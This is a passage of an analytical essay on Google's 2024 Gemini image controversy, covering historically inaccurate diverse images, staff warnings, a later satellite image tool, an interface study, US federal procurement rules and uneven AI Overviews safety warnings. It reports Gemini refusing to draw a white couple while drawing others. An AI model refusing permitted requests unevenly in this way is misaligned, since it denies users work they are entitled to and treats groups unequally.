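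Mitchell also thought Google foresaw one problem and missed the other because a bias towards white people was an easily predictable public relations disaster, especially for a company whose photo app had once labelled Black people as gorillas. Mitchell has a grievance because Google fired her, and she was inferring the system's design from its output. Still, she agrees on this point with people who share little of her politics. Newton thought Google had been trying to avoid bad publicity, and Thompson's first explanation was also fear of criticism.

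### Whether Google intended the historical images

All four groups accept that Google intervened on purpose. The Quillette writer argued that no unguided process would learn what Nazi uniforms looked like and then depict the men in them as African. That is right, but it proves only that someone had added a rule about diversity. Calling the soldiers themselves "deliberately engineered" would require showing that somebody at Google wanted such pictures or knowingly accepted them.

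The reported rewriting system would have produced the soldiers even if nobody at Google wanted them, because it did not check the historical context. Solana's own sources said that the Gemini team saw the Black and Asian Nazis as the real failure, because such pictures offended people of colour. A team with that view would probably not have released them on purpose. The restriction on Nazi images also suggests that the pictures were unintended, although it may not have worked every time, since Block and Reingold describe results for the search term "Nazis".

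Silver's argument still holds, since it doesn't depend on intent. A tester who asked for images of a dozen historical groups would very probably have seen the problem. Either nobody at Google ran such a test, or somebody did and Google released the feature anyway.

### What staff knew before launch

According to Solana, people close to the project said colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification". The team also understood that its diversity system made even harmless results worse. He did not say who gave the warning, when, or whether it mentioned history. WIRED's testers feared instead that the model would insult minorities.

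Both reports can be true, because the testers had used an uncensored model, while Solana's sources were talking about the product after Google had added its corrections. Android Authority suggests that Google overcorrected in response to the testers, but the order of events is uncertain. One of Solana's sources estimated that diversity work took "probably half" of the engineering hours. If that is right, the work was not a last-minute reaction.

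Both reports are weakly sourced. Solana wrote of "woke lunacy" at Google, and his interviewees were eager to complain. WIRED interviewed many more people and put its claims about Bard to Google, but its account of the image testers rests on very few of them. The reports are more credible together because their sources complained of opposite faults yet agreed on the main point, that employees raised problems and Google released the feature regardless.

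Google denied the claims about Bard, telling WIRED that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against it. That would still be true even if many individual reviewers had objected.

These warnings weaken the idea that fear kept everyone quiet. The evidence better fits another possibility the Quillette writer allowed for, that some employees spoke up and were "quietly ignored". Brin's explanation is also incomplete, because the testers who asked Google to block pictures of people had found enough to justify a delay. The failure therefore lay at least partly with whoever decided to go ahead.

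### Whether the intervention was one-sided

Frank Fleming, a comedy writer for The Daily Wire, asked Gemini for images of a pope, medieval knights and a Viking, and got dark-skinned people. He then asked for Japanese samurai and Zulu warriors to see whether it would add white people. The Daily Wire reported that it did not.

Fleming worked for an outlet hostile to Google, but his result is believable because many people were getting similar pictures. His requests were not fully comparable, though. "Zulu" names an ethnic group, so under Google's stated rule the app should have left that request alone, whereas "knight" and "Viking" name an occupation and a historical role. One would also expect some asymmetry from a system meant to correct an excess of white people. None of the mechanics in Solana's example was white, for instance.

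The refusals are better evidence because the prompts differed by only one word. Gemini drew a Chinese or Jewish couple but refused to draw a white one. In a New York Times column, Ross Douthat took such refusals, along with Gemini's political answers, as signs of the model's underlying worldview. Newton thought the refusals were a bug rather than a policy, and Raghavan called them unintended.

The refusals were one-sided in their effect, but that doesn't prove intent. Google gained nothing by refusing to draw a white couple, and lopsided safety training could have caused the refusals without anyone choosing them. Even so, the cultural explanation is at its most persuasive here, because people had to select the training examples and decide which refusals to test for. If nearly all of them worried about harm to minorities, they could easily have missed a harm to white users.

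The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker. Maguire worked in the investment business and left in 2019, years before Gemini. Google Ventures called his claims about its hiring "baseless and factually inaccurate". Block and Reingold also report that 88% of employees' political donations in 2020 went to Democrats, but that figure covers only donors and gives no information about the people who tuned the image feature.

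### Accounts that can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Google could have had a defensible aim, used a crude method, hurried the launch and overruled its reviewers, while its staff's shared assumptions kept them from seeing half of the problem. Mitchell and Solana, from opposite sides, both describe a company in which the people who might have prevented the failure had too little influence.

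Fox Business's source said Google had stopped caring about fairness, while Solana's said diversity took up half of the engineering work. Both accounts could be true, because a company can cut back the slow review of how a product treats people and still put a lot of work into a visible remedy for the complaint it fears most. Mitchell's theory about publicity predicts this combination.

Thompson's final claim, that Google felt obliged to tell users what to believe, is the hardest to sustain. It could explain the slant in some of Gemini's text answers, but not why Gemini drew Asian women in German uniform, or why Google apologised within days and switched the feature off.

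### Google Earth in 2026

Pichai's memo had promised "improved launch processes" (Michigan Public, 2024), and a later launch tested that promise. On July 30, 2026, Google added its image generator Nano Banana to Google Earth, so that users could zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there, but it withdrew the tool the next day.

The open-source researcher Henk van Ess had asked Google's satellite image editor for pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he said in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's reporters easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol complex and of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Investigators rely on satellite pictures to check reports from places they can't reach, and van Ess objected that Google was adding a way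 to make fakes to a tool used to catch them. Journalists and media-literacy experts also protested, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026).

Google said that some of the pictures people shared appeared to violate its policies, and that it would work on "stronger guardrails". It stressed that the pictures carried a watermark and had not appeared in the main Google Earth view for other users. Novak (2026) replied in *Google Briefly Turned Google Earth Into an AI Slop Factory* that other AI tools can easily remove watermarks.

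The tool accepted requests it should have refused, the opposite of Gemini's problem with refusals. The fault came to light in much the same way, when outsiders typed in obvious requests and immediately got results that broke Google's own rules. A visual investigator at The Washington Post wondered whether anyone at Google had red-teamed the idea, and the company's statement on the withdrawal did not mention testing.

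A single bad launch can't show how often the new process works, and Google reacted faster than in 2024, within a day instead of three weeks. But fake disasters and military sites are among the first things a reviewer should try in a tool that alters satellite pictures. Haste could explain this lapse, as could the failure Mitchell described in 2024 to work out beforehand how people would use the product. Politics at Google can't explain it, because the tool had nothing to do with diversity.

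## What an image model should show when the user does not say

Better testing would have caught the pictures of the 1943 soldier, because nearly everyone agrees that they were wrong. People agree much less about open requests, where neither the words nor the context specifies anyone's race or sex. A tester who gets four pictures of a person walking a dog can't mark them right or wrong without first deciding what they should show. People in the dispute over Gemini gave three different answers: a range of people, whatever matches the facts, or whatever the user chooses.

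### Reasons for each answer

One argument for showing a range of people is that image models repeat stereotypes unless developers correct them, so a company that leaves the output alone still gives users a slanted set of pictures. Raghavan gave a more practical reason, that a varied set is more likely to suit users around the world.

It is difficult to decide how wide the range should be. Half of the nurses shown could be men, or one in eight. Racial groups could appear equally often or in proportion to their numbers. Someone at the company has to choose, and users usually can't see the choice.

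People who want pictures to match the facts can appeal to a standard the company doesn't control. But they may mean either historical accuracy, which a historian can judge from one picture, or statistical accuracy, which is hard to judge from a few. About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women. If a model drew women at exactly that rate, about 57% of users who asked for four pictures of a nurse would see only women (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57), and some of them would reasonably suspect a stereotype.

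Statistical accuracy also depends on which population the images are meant to match, and a request for "a chief executive" does not specify a country. Supporters of varied images add that the current make-up of a profession partly reflects past exclusion, and that a picture for a careers leaflet need not reproduce it.

Letting the user decide avoids much of this. A request for "a nurse" could come from someone making a recruitment poster, illustrating a novel or preparing a lecture on sex ratios in hospitals, and only that person knows which. Google moved in this direction with its July 2024 principles for Gemini. But when the user doesn't say whom to show, the app must still ask, offer choices or draw somebody. If it draws somebody without any correction, the training pictures determine who appears, and asking every time will annoy the many people who don't care.

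### The same requests under each answer

| Request | Show a range | Match the facts | Leave it to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person walking a dog | People of varied race, sex and age | The mix of dog owners in some chosen country | Draw anyone, and make changes easy |
| A nurse or a chief executive today | Men and women of several races in both jobs | Mostly female nurses and mostly male executives, in the real proportions | Ask, or offer several versions |
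| A US senator from the 1800s | Men only, with Black senators perhaps shown more often than their numbers warrant | Men, nearly all of them white | A plausible senator, unless the user wants something else |
| A German soldier in 1943 | A white man, with rare exceptions | A white man, with rare exceptions | The same, unless the user wants something else |
| The Founding Fathers as Black women | As requested | As requested, perhaps with a label | As requested |

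Openly counterfactual requests cause little trouble. If a user asks for the Founding Fathers as Black women, nobody who has read the prompt will mistake the picture for a historical depiction. A supporter of historical accuracy could still want it labeled, because pictures circulate without their prompts.

The pictures of German soldiers in 1943 that made Gemini notorious are wrong under all three answers. They also broke Google's own stated rule, so people argued more about why that had happened than about the rule.

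Rare exceptions are harder to handle. Two US senators of the 1800s, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce of Mississippi, were Black. Revels, the first, took his seat in 1870, so a picture of a Black senator is historically accurate for the 1870s but not for earlier decades. A model that put a Black senator in every set of four images of 1800s senators would still overstate how common they were, since several hundred men sat in the Senate during the century.

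The German army of 1943 included the Indian Legion, a few thousand men recruited mostly from prisoners of war. A picture of an Indian man in German uniform can therefore be accurate, although one of an Asian woman in the same uniform is not. A filter that rejected every non-white German soldier would remove some accurate pictures. But a picture of an Indian soldier without a unit badge or a caption would mislead most viewers about who fought for Germany.

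Showing a range of people has almost no downside when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog. No historical record contradicts such a picture, and hardly anyone uses one to learn about dog owners.

The real disagreement is about how to depict a nurse or a chief executive, and it is narrower than it looks. DALL-E 2 drew nearly all its chief executives as white men, while about 30% of American chief executives are women. People who want images to show a range of people and people who want statistical accuracy should both want more women in those pictures. They disagree about whether the share should rise above 30%. Raising it to 50% makes sense if the pictures are meant to show who could do the job rather than who does it.

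### A test of showing people the choices

Researchers at the University of Washington built an interface that gives users competing interpretations of their request. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls it "agonistic", after a school of political thought which holds that conflict over meaning is permanent and that democracies should give it a productive outlet.

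When a user enters a subject, the software searches Wikipedia for related pages and ranks them by the number of edits per editor, a rough measure of controversy. GPT-4o reads sections of the top 20 pages and writes descriptions of the subject that challenge what an average person would picture. Each description comes with a small image, a source and a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...". The user picks one and can edit it before getting full pictures.

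Shaw and colleagues compared this with three other interfaces. One sent the prompt straight to the image model, and another suggested more detailed prompts. The third, modelled on Gemini, silently rewrote the prompt to specify each person's descent and gender, using an instruction that had allegedly leaked from DALL-E. All four used the same image model.

Twenty-nine students each took part in a session of about an hour. They chose a subject, such as World War II, Jesus or a gun owner, and made a collage of ten pictures with the plain interface. They then tried to improve the collage with the other three interfaces, in varying order, while explaining their choices aloud.

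The silent rewriting did badly. Students replaced an average of 1.7 pictures while using it and 3.1 while using the agonistic interface. They also felt less in control with it than with the plain interface. They gave diversity as a reason for adding 24% of the pictures they took from the rewriting interface and 45% of those from the agonistic one. Although the rewriting was meant to add diversity, it did no better than the plain interface on this measure. The paper's introduction gives the two percentages as 28% and 48%, but the lower figures fit its other results.

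Some objections were about factual accuracy. One student thought the people in racially diverse pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked out of place in that period. Others found the diversity inauthentic. A student who got a racially mixed group of World War II soldiers worried that such pictures would spread misconceptions and encourage "colorblind racism". Robertson's objection to the diverse senators was similar.

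The agonistic interface drew variety from the subject of the prompt. It offered Haiti's declaration to a student who had imagined the signing of the Declaration of Independence as white men around a table, and the student realised that many countries have one. Another student hesitated to include non-white women in a collage on women's suffrage because many American suffragist leaders held racist views, but included them after reading about the organisations that Black women had led.

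Shaw and colleagues conclude that designers should stop treating diversity and fact as opposites. They criticise the idea of a "factuality tax", the loss of accuracy that Wan and colleagues found when image models were instructed to show diversity. Their examples show that this loss is avoidable for some subjects. The Haitian picture is both more diverse and accurate, and a similar search on German soldiers could turn up the Indian Legion. But this works only where the historical record contains such cases, and there were no women in the Senate of 1850.

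They also mention the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of colour as the Founding Fathers and won acclaim. The comparison is less helpful to Gemini than it seems, because theatregoers know that the casting is deliberate, while Gemini's users had not been told that it was making a similar choice.

The study is more useful for learning what annoys people than for deciding what a mass-market app should do. Its participants all came from one American university and had set aside time to think about how to represent a subject. Someone who wants a quick picture of a nurse may not want to look through 20 interpretations. The results also don't show how much the controversies mattered. Students rated an interface that only suggested more detailed prompts about as highly for appropriateness and control as the one that used controversies, so visible options may account for much of the benefit.

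### A federal rule on neutral AI

In July 2025, the United States government addressed the question as a buyer of AI. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives as its first example "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name Gemini, but the details match. Its next example, "another" model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements, closely resembles what Fox News Digital had found when it tested Gemini.

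The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Trump wrote that the model had made its mistakes because it was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". This is partly right, since Google had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people. But there is no good evidence that anyone told the system to put diversity ahead of accuracy, and the prompt rewriter Solana described never compared the two. It lacked a check on historical context, which a company can leave out without holding any ideology,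 so the truth-seeking principle addresses the fault better than the neutrality principle.

The main objection to the order is that it takes a side while requiring neutrality. It counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, along with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer who corrected a model that drew almost every chief executive as a white man would be manipulating representation, even though the correction would make the pictures more accurate. Trump's defenders could answer that the truth-seeking principle allows this correction. The order does not specify whether truth-seeking or neutrality takes precedence when they conflict.

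The order's provision on disclosure is more promising. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. Rewriting a user's prompt might then be acceptable if the user could read the rewrite, since the problem would be hiding it. The order is therefore closer to leaving the choice to users than its language about truth suggests.

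The order's leading example is an image generator, but its requirements cover only models that produce "natural-language responses". It leaves other models to later guidance.

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued that guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025. Vought (2025) told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. His version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which softens the objection about taking sides. For image generators, agencies need to use the guidance only "where practicable" to decide which documents to request.

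Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides and a way to report bad output. An agency can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. In Lawfare in March, Hickok (2026) objected that vendors can evaluate themselves under this arrangement and that existing contracts get weak scrutiny. The criticism is reasonable, since Google's own launch tests had not prevented the images of 1943 soldiers.

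Some agencies have since applied the guidance more strictly than others. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the guidance's requirements on to contracting staff in May. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates for both principles and reminded its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, loosened its draft contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft. Some of the complaints concerned its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most uses of that phrase, according to *GSA issued an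 AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

Neither the GSA's clause nor Vought's memo contains a rule for who should appear in a picture of a nurse. The clause took effect on October 19, and the GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking is still to come. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

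### Google's systems since 2025

Google's current image models, the Nano Banana line, are hard to judge on any of these standards because no model card or independent test appears to report how they handle open requests or how often they put the wrong people into historical scenes. The nearest evidence is from Mucher and colleagues, who found that a different Google model, Imagen 4 Fast, showed too many white people in jobs compared with the census. That result satisfies neither supporters of a range nor supporters of statistical accuracy, but it doesn't establish how Nano Banana behaves.

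In August 2026 Google's text answers had a related problem. Users typed into Google Search that they were alone with a member of some group, without saying why, and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the search results, filled in the missing purpose. Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African", and the answer included advice to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got a similar warning for "an Indian" (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, 2026).

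Google's AI Overview gave the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra a warning for the query "am alone with a muslim", but not when the word was "christian" or "hindu" (*Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, 2026). Similarly, AI Mode, Google's conversational search, gave emergency numbers when the companion was Moroccan but referred to a friendly get-together when the companion was Spanish, according to Bladi.net's *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026). The story spread through the French press, as Euronews reported in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

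Other users got the reverse. Sexton (2026), in *Is Google Gemini Racist, Anti-Racist or Just Dumb?*, collected posts in which Gemini gave safety advice about being alone with "a white person" but not about being alone with a Black person. Sexton, who writes for the conservative site HotAir, could no longer reproduce that result, although several users had posted it. He suggested that mentioning a minority set off an anti-racism safeguard that overrode the safety advice. That might explain his examples, but not the warnings about Africans and Indians that Tangermann and Christian reported on the same day.

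Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports that Google conceded in a post on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. Google added that results varied a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". The examples in both directions support this, and Mitra had also noted that answers probably differed by place, time and user. But warnings can vary between searches and still appear more often for some groups. Checking this would require running the same sentence many times for each group and counting the warnings, and Google gave no such figures in the quoted reply.

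The search answers treated groups differently without a reason, whereas the pictures of German soldiers failed to reflect a real difference between groups. An instruction to treat every group alike would have helped with the search answers but would not have changed the pictures.
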